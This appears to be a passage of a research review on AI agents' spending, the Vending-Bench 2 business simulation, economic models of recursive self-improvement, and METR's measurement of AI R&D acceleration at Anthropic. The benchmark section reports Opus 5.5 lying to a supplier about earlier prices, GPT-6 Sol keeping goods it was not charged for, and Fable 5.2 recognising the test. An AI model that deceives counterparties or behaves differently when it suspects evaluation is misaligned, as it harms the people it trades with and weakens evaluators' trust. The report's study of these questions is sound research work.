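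### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs simulations, in which different models can face the same conditions. In the original Vending-Bench, every model had some runs that went badly wrong, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to a full context window, so more memory would probably not have prevented them.

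*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the vending machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. If the agent misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. Only the bank balance on the last day counts, so unsold stock doesn't add to the score.

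The table shows average final balances for eight models, as Andon Labs published them in September and November 2026.

| Model | Final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

All of these models made a profit. But according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly four times the best result in the table. This estimate does not come from people playing the simulation.

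Newer models do not always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came 12th on the full list. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a post by Andon Labs, describes Fable 5.2 as a timid buyer that placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. If a drink sells for $2.50, paying $1.40 for it instead of $1.00 cuts the profit on each can from $1.50 to $1.10, or by more than a quarter.

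Fable 5.2 also recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It correctly suspected that the failing suppliers and unhappy customers were part of the test. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model's reluctance to take risks, and Fable 5.2 also had trouble keeping track of earlier events. An agent that suspects a trap may buy less than it would in a real shop, so the score may not predict how it would handle real money.

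The simulation can also reward conduct that would harm a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Such savings raise the final balance. GPT-6 Astra earned more than either model, and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

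Running the agent for a simulated year also cost $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra cost $706 more than Sol in real money and earned about $1,100 more in simulated money. That difference in earnings is about as large as the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Astra's score alone.

### Do agents spend too much or too little?

On Reddit, passages about agents running idle or using wasteful methods outnumber those about agents stopping too soon by more than five to one. The laboratory results are more evenly divided between the two problems. Agents often exceeded their token limits and recognised a failing run only near its end, but web-search agents left most of their calls unused, and the Opus agents in the shadow evaluations spent less than half of their research credit.

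Users see the bill and the hours of waiting, but they rarely learn which promising approach an agent dropped after a few minutes. If the agent hands in a report that looks finished, the user may only think that the report is weak. Mittal and colleagues left out complaints about an agent's ability, so they would not have counted this one. Researchers who set a budget, by contrast, can see exactly how much of it is left.

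An agent can also waste money and stop too early in the same run. Suppose it has $100 and spends $30, including $20 on rereading the same files. It then stops with $70 left, without trying a $10 experiment that would probably have solved the problem. Claudius made both kinds of mistake in one shop. It bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost, and it ignored an easy profit of about $85 on soft drinks.

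Leaving part of a budget unspent is not necessarily a fault. A user who pays for every token keeps whatever the agent doesn't spend, whereas leftover credit in the shadow evaluations had no other use.

Agents may make both mistakes because they work until a task looks finished, rather than judging whether another step is worthwhile. A failed test or an error message shows that a program is unfinished, so the agent tries again, as DeepSeek-Chat did when it used all ten of its commands on one easy problem. A draft of a research paper produces no error message, so the agent can stop once it has filled every section. None of the experiments described so far tests this explanation directly, and it can't be complete, because the model matters as well as the task. On the retail tasks they failed to solve, GPT-5.4 usually gave up, while Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching.

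A general remedy for overspending or for stopping early can make the other mistake worse. A spending cap ends an endless loop, but it doesn't help an agent that stops early, and it may cut off work that was about to succeed. A harness that restarts the agent whenever it stops prevents early stopping but can encourage overspending, as the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. Anthropic found narrower changes useful in its shop. Showing Claudius what it had paid for each item, and making it check costs before quoting a price, improved particular decisions without pushing it to spend more or less overall.

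## Economic models of self-improvement with scarce resources

Under Amdahl's law, agents that took over most AI research would still be limited by the parts of the work they could not speed up. Suppose thinking and coding take 90% of the time, and running experiments takes the other 10%. If agents do the thinking and coding 100 times faster, the research takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of its original time, which makes it about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than ten times faster, because the experiments would still take as long as before.

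This calculation assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, researchers can often replace one with the other. By reading old results carefully, they may learn that a new design will fail and avoid a training run. A team with plenty of chips can try a hundred settings instead of working out which one is best. How much scarce compute would slow self-improvement depends largely on how much of one kind of work can replace the other.

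### A production function for AI research

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Here the inputs are research compute *K* and research labour *L*, which is the thinking and coding done by people or agents. The output is research effort *F*. The usual choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

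*F* = (*aK*ᵐ + (1 − *a*)*L*ᵐ)¹ᐟᵐ, where *m* = 1 − 1/*σ*

The weight *a* measures the importance of compute at the starting point, and the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by *σ*%. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*ᵃ*L*¹⁻ᵃ.

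Both inputs and research effort are scaled to equal 1 today, and compute stays fixed while agents multiply the labour. If *σ* is below 1, *m* is negative, so *L*ᵐ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and research effort approaches a cap of *a*¹ᐟᵐ. With equal weights (*a* = ½), the cap is 2 to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*).

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
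|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | about 500 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no cap |

The cap on effort is very sensitive to the elasticity, but effort can stay far below a high cap even after a very large increase in labour. Although the cap is about 500 times the starting level at an elasticity of 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort only 17 times. A tenfold increase in labour gives much more similar results across elasticities, so early progress under automation would be weak evidence of where the cap lies.

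The cap also depends on the weight given to compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, raising that weight from a half to two thirds lowers the cap from 5 to 2.6. Amdahl's law is the special case with an elasticity of 0.5, where a compute weight of 10% reproduces the ninefold speed-up above.

Even without a cap, progress may not accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe this using the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If better software brought a proportional increase in research effort, progress would speed up with returns above 1 and fade with returns below 1. With an elasticity of 1 and fixed compute, however, doubling labour less than doubles research effort, so returns must exceed 1/(1 − *a*) for progress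 to speed up.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of AI research spending and use that share as the weight. The returns would then have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of their central estimates. They have little confidence in those estimates, which rest partly on counts of published papers and on a single average rate of software progress.

### Four companies, two opposite answers

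*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the paper examines how strongly the companies shifted from labour to compute in response.

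Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58. The companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, which suggests that compute and labor can easily replace each other. On this estimate, a fixed supply of compute would not cap research effort.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Larger models need larger experiments, so the price of each experiment rose even as compute became cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

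If the elasticity is above 1, agents that could fully replace human researchers might set off an intelligence explosion, in which the quality of algorithms grows ever faster. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each advance to make further proportional gains easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

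Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An error in that fraction would not affect the estimates if the true fraction stayed constant, but the companies may well have changed it over the decade. The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

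The first estimate also depends on how the researchers price compute. Under one alternative method, it drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, though the margin of error includes 1. The second estimate stays close to zero in most checks. Whitfill and Wu point out a weakness in the first specification, because accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result if the amount of compute were the right measure.

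### Could agents manage with the compute they have?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson argues that they might. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software without additional hardware.

Davidson was responding to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which takes an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that, with this figure, a software-driven acceleration would fade before efficiency improved tenfold. Estimates from elsewhere in the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, corresponding to caps of roughly 2 to 100.

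Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. Economists typically estimate it from periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change that ratio a thousandfold or more. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

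Businesses also need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and long-run estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher than short-run ones. A factory might take years to make good use of a sudden surplus of workers. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking agents could reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that a cap below 10 is implausible. It would mean that trillions of superhuman researchers could not make AI progress ten times faster with today's chips, even though they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small models and optimise every part of the software.

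Software improvements may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a given model, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. The same improvement might double the number of agents the laboratory can run. If both inputs double, so does research effort, whatever the elasticity. The caps in the table would then no longer apply, because they assume a fixed supply of experiments.

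Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a cap of at least 32. At those values, limited compute would do little to slow an explosion early on but could slow it later. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) in less than a year without more hardware.

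Epoch AI considers such an explosion unlikely. It notes that AI has had unusually fast software progress and growth in experimental compute, each at three to four times a year. This would make sense if progress depended on experiments, although the two could have risen together for other reasons. Epoch AI adds that software libraries and coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without causing a dramatic acceleration. That evidence comes from the time of GPT-4.5, before AI companies gave agents a large part of their own coding. Epoch AI also concedes that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

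### The test from past growth in compute

The history of AI since 2012 is hard to reconcile with a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute. By 2025, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of perhaps 100 million, and the human effort devoted to the most advanced models by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the elasticity had been 0.7 throughout and the two inputs had started with equal weights, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that a company trying to get the most research for its money would spend only about 2% of its research budget on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the real share is between 59% and 75%.

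Counting large experiments instead of raw compute avoids this objection. The biggest training runs have grown about as fast as the total supply of compute, or faster, so the number of experiments near that size has not risen sharply. A company then has to spend more on compute every year to keep running the same number, which fits the high share of spending that goes to compute.

Davidson replies that this version would have predicted a slowdown. The world can run fewer of these near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that researchers can manage with fewer. But the experiments they ran used more and more compute, which would not happen in an explosion on fixed hardware.

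The disagreement therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. It found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. This supports the view that compute would limit progress, but the evidence comes from discoveries made by people, and agents with far more time to think might learn more from small tests.

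Experiments could address the question more directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They also suggest testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Checking a method at the largest scale takes about as much compute as training a leading model.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

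In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much one improvement contributes to the next, without choosing a production function. In the loop they study, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort and so make algorithms more efficient still. If each gain leads to a proportionally larger one, progress accelerates without more people or compute.

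Their rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For self-improvement to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

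Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The older model had no clearly measurable effect on programmers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

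Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and the effect on coding is usually larger than the effect on research as a whole. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If most of the gain came with the last few points, the newest models could already be above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean lower returns to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal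 coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The bottlenecks already described can also change the strength of the loop. As models improve, each further gain may add less to research effort if the number of experiments stays the same. An acceleration may also stop when agents exhaust the improvements they are good at finding. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

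*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits progress in the self-improvement loop into two kinds. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, while gains in capability alone spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

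Both kinds of progress must therefore have returns above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. With inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, the calculation produces an explosion in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability. The calculation also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of compute for either could prevent some of those explosions.

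These economic models mostly hold hardware fixed, but AI companies keep buying more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. More capable AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, creating a second feedback loop that is slower than the one through software. This second loop depends on factories, electricity and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

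### Data and training time

An agent with enough compute may still lack the right data. Models learn easily from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers and keep the correct ones for training. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) suggests that self-generated data from simulations and the real world could overcome a shortage of high-quality text.

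AI may need human experience to learn skills that are harder to check. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that these include many AI research skills, such as choosing promising ideas, coordinating projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the recordings and learning how to train on them would take months or longer.

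Davidson is more optimistic about data too. People learn to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from much less data must be possible, and automated researchers might discover how. Money may also help, since AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says a shortage of experts limits its work. For instance, the company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to train models to resist malicious instructions, and few good ones are available to hire.

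A shortage of data would probably affect some fields much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in easily checked work, such as mathematics and software, than across the whole economy. Algorithms could then improve quickly while progress remained slow in fields where work is harder to check.

Training also takes time, which more chips cannot always shorten. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some steps of a training run must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips. A million agents also have to combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work.

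Most economic models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell adds a limit on how much work can usefully be done in parallel. If better technology raises that limit as fast as the number of automated researchers grows, progress explodes as in the standard models. If the limit rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research.

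Developers can choose how strongly training time limits them. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and each new model doubles the efficiency of training. If the developer uses every gain to finish sooner, the next runs take 45 days, 22.5 days and so on, and the whole series never takes more than 180 days. If the developer uses the gains to train more capable models instead, each run still takes 90 days, and the developer gets only about four rounds of improvement a year.

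*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a general limit on how fast gains from AI self-improvement can grow. It uses a reproduction number, similar to the one used for epidemics, that compares the boost better AI gives to research with the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, but it cannot multiply by more than that number per cycle, however fast the research. For example, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain grows by at most 50% every six months.

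### What less waste could add

The calculations so far treat all research compute as equally useful, but agents waste some of it, as they did with the repeated training runs in InnovationEval.

Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs for experiments, and its agents spend 40% of the GPU time on runs they learn something from. The company has the equivalent of 400 fully useful GPUs. If better planning raises the share to 80%, it has the equivalent of 800, so it has doubled its effective research compute without buying more chips.

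The company cannot repeat this gain, because even perfect planning would add only another quarter to what it gets at 80%. If its compute supply doubled every seven months, like the world's, the improvement from 40% to 80% would equal seven months of ordinary growth. The company would keep that advantage as its supply grew, but the improvement would not make the supply grow faster.

The doubling helps more when compute is scarcer relative to labour. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 and unlimited labour, it raises the cap on research effort from 5 to 10 times today's level. With today's balance of labour and compute, it raises research effort by only 38%, because labour is also scarce. Careful budgeting therefore becomes more valuable as agents make labour more plentiful.

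Automation could also lower the useful share of compute. Suppose human researchers use 80% of their compute well, and the agents that replace them use only 40% well. The cap then falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold, which cancels some of the benefit of having far more researchers until the agents learn to choose better experiments.

Burtsev's model also separates such gains from the feedback loop itself. In its simplest version, extra research throughput speeds up progress without changing whether gains grow from one cycle to the next. A one-time doubling of the useful share of compute would act this way if it had no further effect on the loop. Reducing the compute each experiment needs could be repeated, because each new generation of AI might find a way to learn the same thing from a smaller training run, whereas the useful share can't exceed 100%.

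## Measured research speed at AI companies

The economic models depend on an estimate of how much research speeds up when agents do more of it, and for years most of these estimates were guesses. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers examine its internal records, and OpenAI published a measure of its models' progress since 2022. Both companies' data show faster progress, but it is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from agents rather than larger budgets.

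### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They wanted to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

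The main measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

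| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---:|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 times |

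METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes, in its account of METR's caveats, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. A slow starting period would make later progress look faster.

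Anthropic may also have been catching up. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the company's publicly visible acceleration came from closing the gap with the leading models. A company that is behind can copy proven methods, which is easier than finding new ones.

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR considers this share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of these explains why it lasted.

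People still directed the research. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and made few contributions entirely on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute described the same division of labour in November.

### What Anthropic withheld

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

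METR saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times as more data arrived. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so readers can't tell whether agents needed fewer experiments or Anthropic had enough chips to run more of them.

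Anthropic has its own reason to measure the pace carefully, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold as two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause.

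Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. In the public version of its August report, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

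METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so no one can say with confidence whether it is above or below 2.

### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

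Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls on the office chat system, users of the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

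People may also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The claim is true if Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI help but with technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author considered that very unlikely. An engineer who builds ten small tools in a day may feel ten times as productive, even if the company would never have paid someone to build nine of them.

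In a survey published in May, METR (2026) instead asked people about the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

Counting code avoids relying on opinion, but it can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as before. Anthropic says the gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller, because the count measures the amount of code rather than its quality.

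In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated how much the eightfold increase in code could raise a researcher's total output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and both matter equally. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, total output in a standard economic model rises to 8⁰·⁵, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The figure would be higher if agents also helped with reading, planning or writing.

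Research increases by less than output per researcher, because experiments also need compute. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, then 2.8 times the labour with the same compute multiplies research effort by only 1.4. Even a true twelvefold gain in labour would multiply it by only 2.3.

The effect on the models' scores would be even smaller, since some of their improvement comes directly from larger training runs. Suppose half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better methods. If the twelvefold gain made methods improve 2.3 times as fast and training compute kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.3). These weights are rough, but the example shows how a very large gain for each person could fit with METR's much smaller estimate for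 the company.

### Progress still depends on growing compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This finding concerns only whether compute growth sped up. Compute could still have contributed to progress, since Anthropic was using more of it throughout, as Rodriguez points out.

Suppose again that growing training compute used to provide half of all progress. If the total pace doubles while compute grows at the old rate, better methods must now provide three times as much progress as before, rising from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total pace. If compute then stopped growing, the total would fall from 2 times the old pace to 1.5 times at most. It would probably fall further, because researchers would have to test their growing number of ideas without extra chips.

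Besides training, AI companies pay for experiments, staff, data and the tokens their agents use, and each of these could have grown faster even if training compute did not. Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not show how much of the gain came from AI. It is also compatible with METR's view, because money spent on running agents counts as both higher spending and automation.

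One set of benchmark results is weak evidence that progress depends on how many attempts and tools a model is allowed. Epoch AI checked whether four measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time that developers started training models to reason at length. Three did. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, kept rising at the same rate. That test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, so the result may reflect what developers trained for as well as the limits.

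### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

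*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures for the company's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. The earlier rate was low because pretraining had barely improved for almost three years. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4. OpenAI's models still became much more capable in those years, mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss does not capture this stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o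 and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

OpenAI attributes the faster fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the same explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Once OpenAI solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of work and use the spare compute within a few months. If so, the rapid fall is partly a one-time effect of this backlog and should slow once OpenAI has used it up.

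The measurement may be less reliable than the smooth lines make it look. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which could make it hard to compare losses from before and after the change.

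Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns against relying on it alone to limit AI development, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that a limit based on loss would encourage companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning. Loss could then stay flat while spending and ability rose.

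### Long tasks in tests and short tasks at work

The abilities of individual agents are another possible sign of faster research. METR reported on them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows the 80% horizon growing from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

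Naam compares forecasts based on benchmark scores with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's own figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. A benchmark-based forecast gives task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

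Part of the gap arises because human time is measured differently in the two kinds of data. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist inside an AI company might be up to ten times as fast. That could leave only a three- or fourfold gap unexplained. Real tasks are also less tidy than test tasks, and a request a colleague would understand may be unclear to an agent. Naam adds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, which a fixed difference in measurement would not explain.

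These short task lengths are consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic. A researcher who hands over dozens of 15-minute jobs a day can work much faster, even if no agent can be trusted with a job that takes a week. The short task lengths are stronger evidence against forecasts that agents will soon run whole projects, because a person still has to choose the jobs, check the results and fix about one in five.

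### Will the acceleration continue?

Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year if the acceleration compounds. thezvi also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, because METR found no clear bottleneck. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on automation and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. OpenAI thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, though it notes that research on AI models relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

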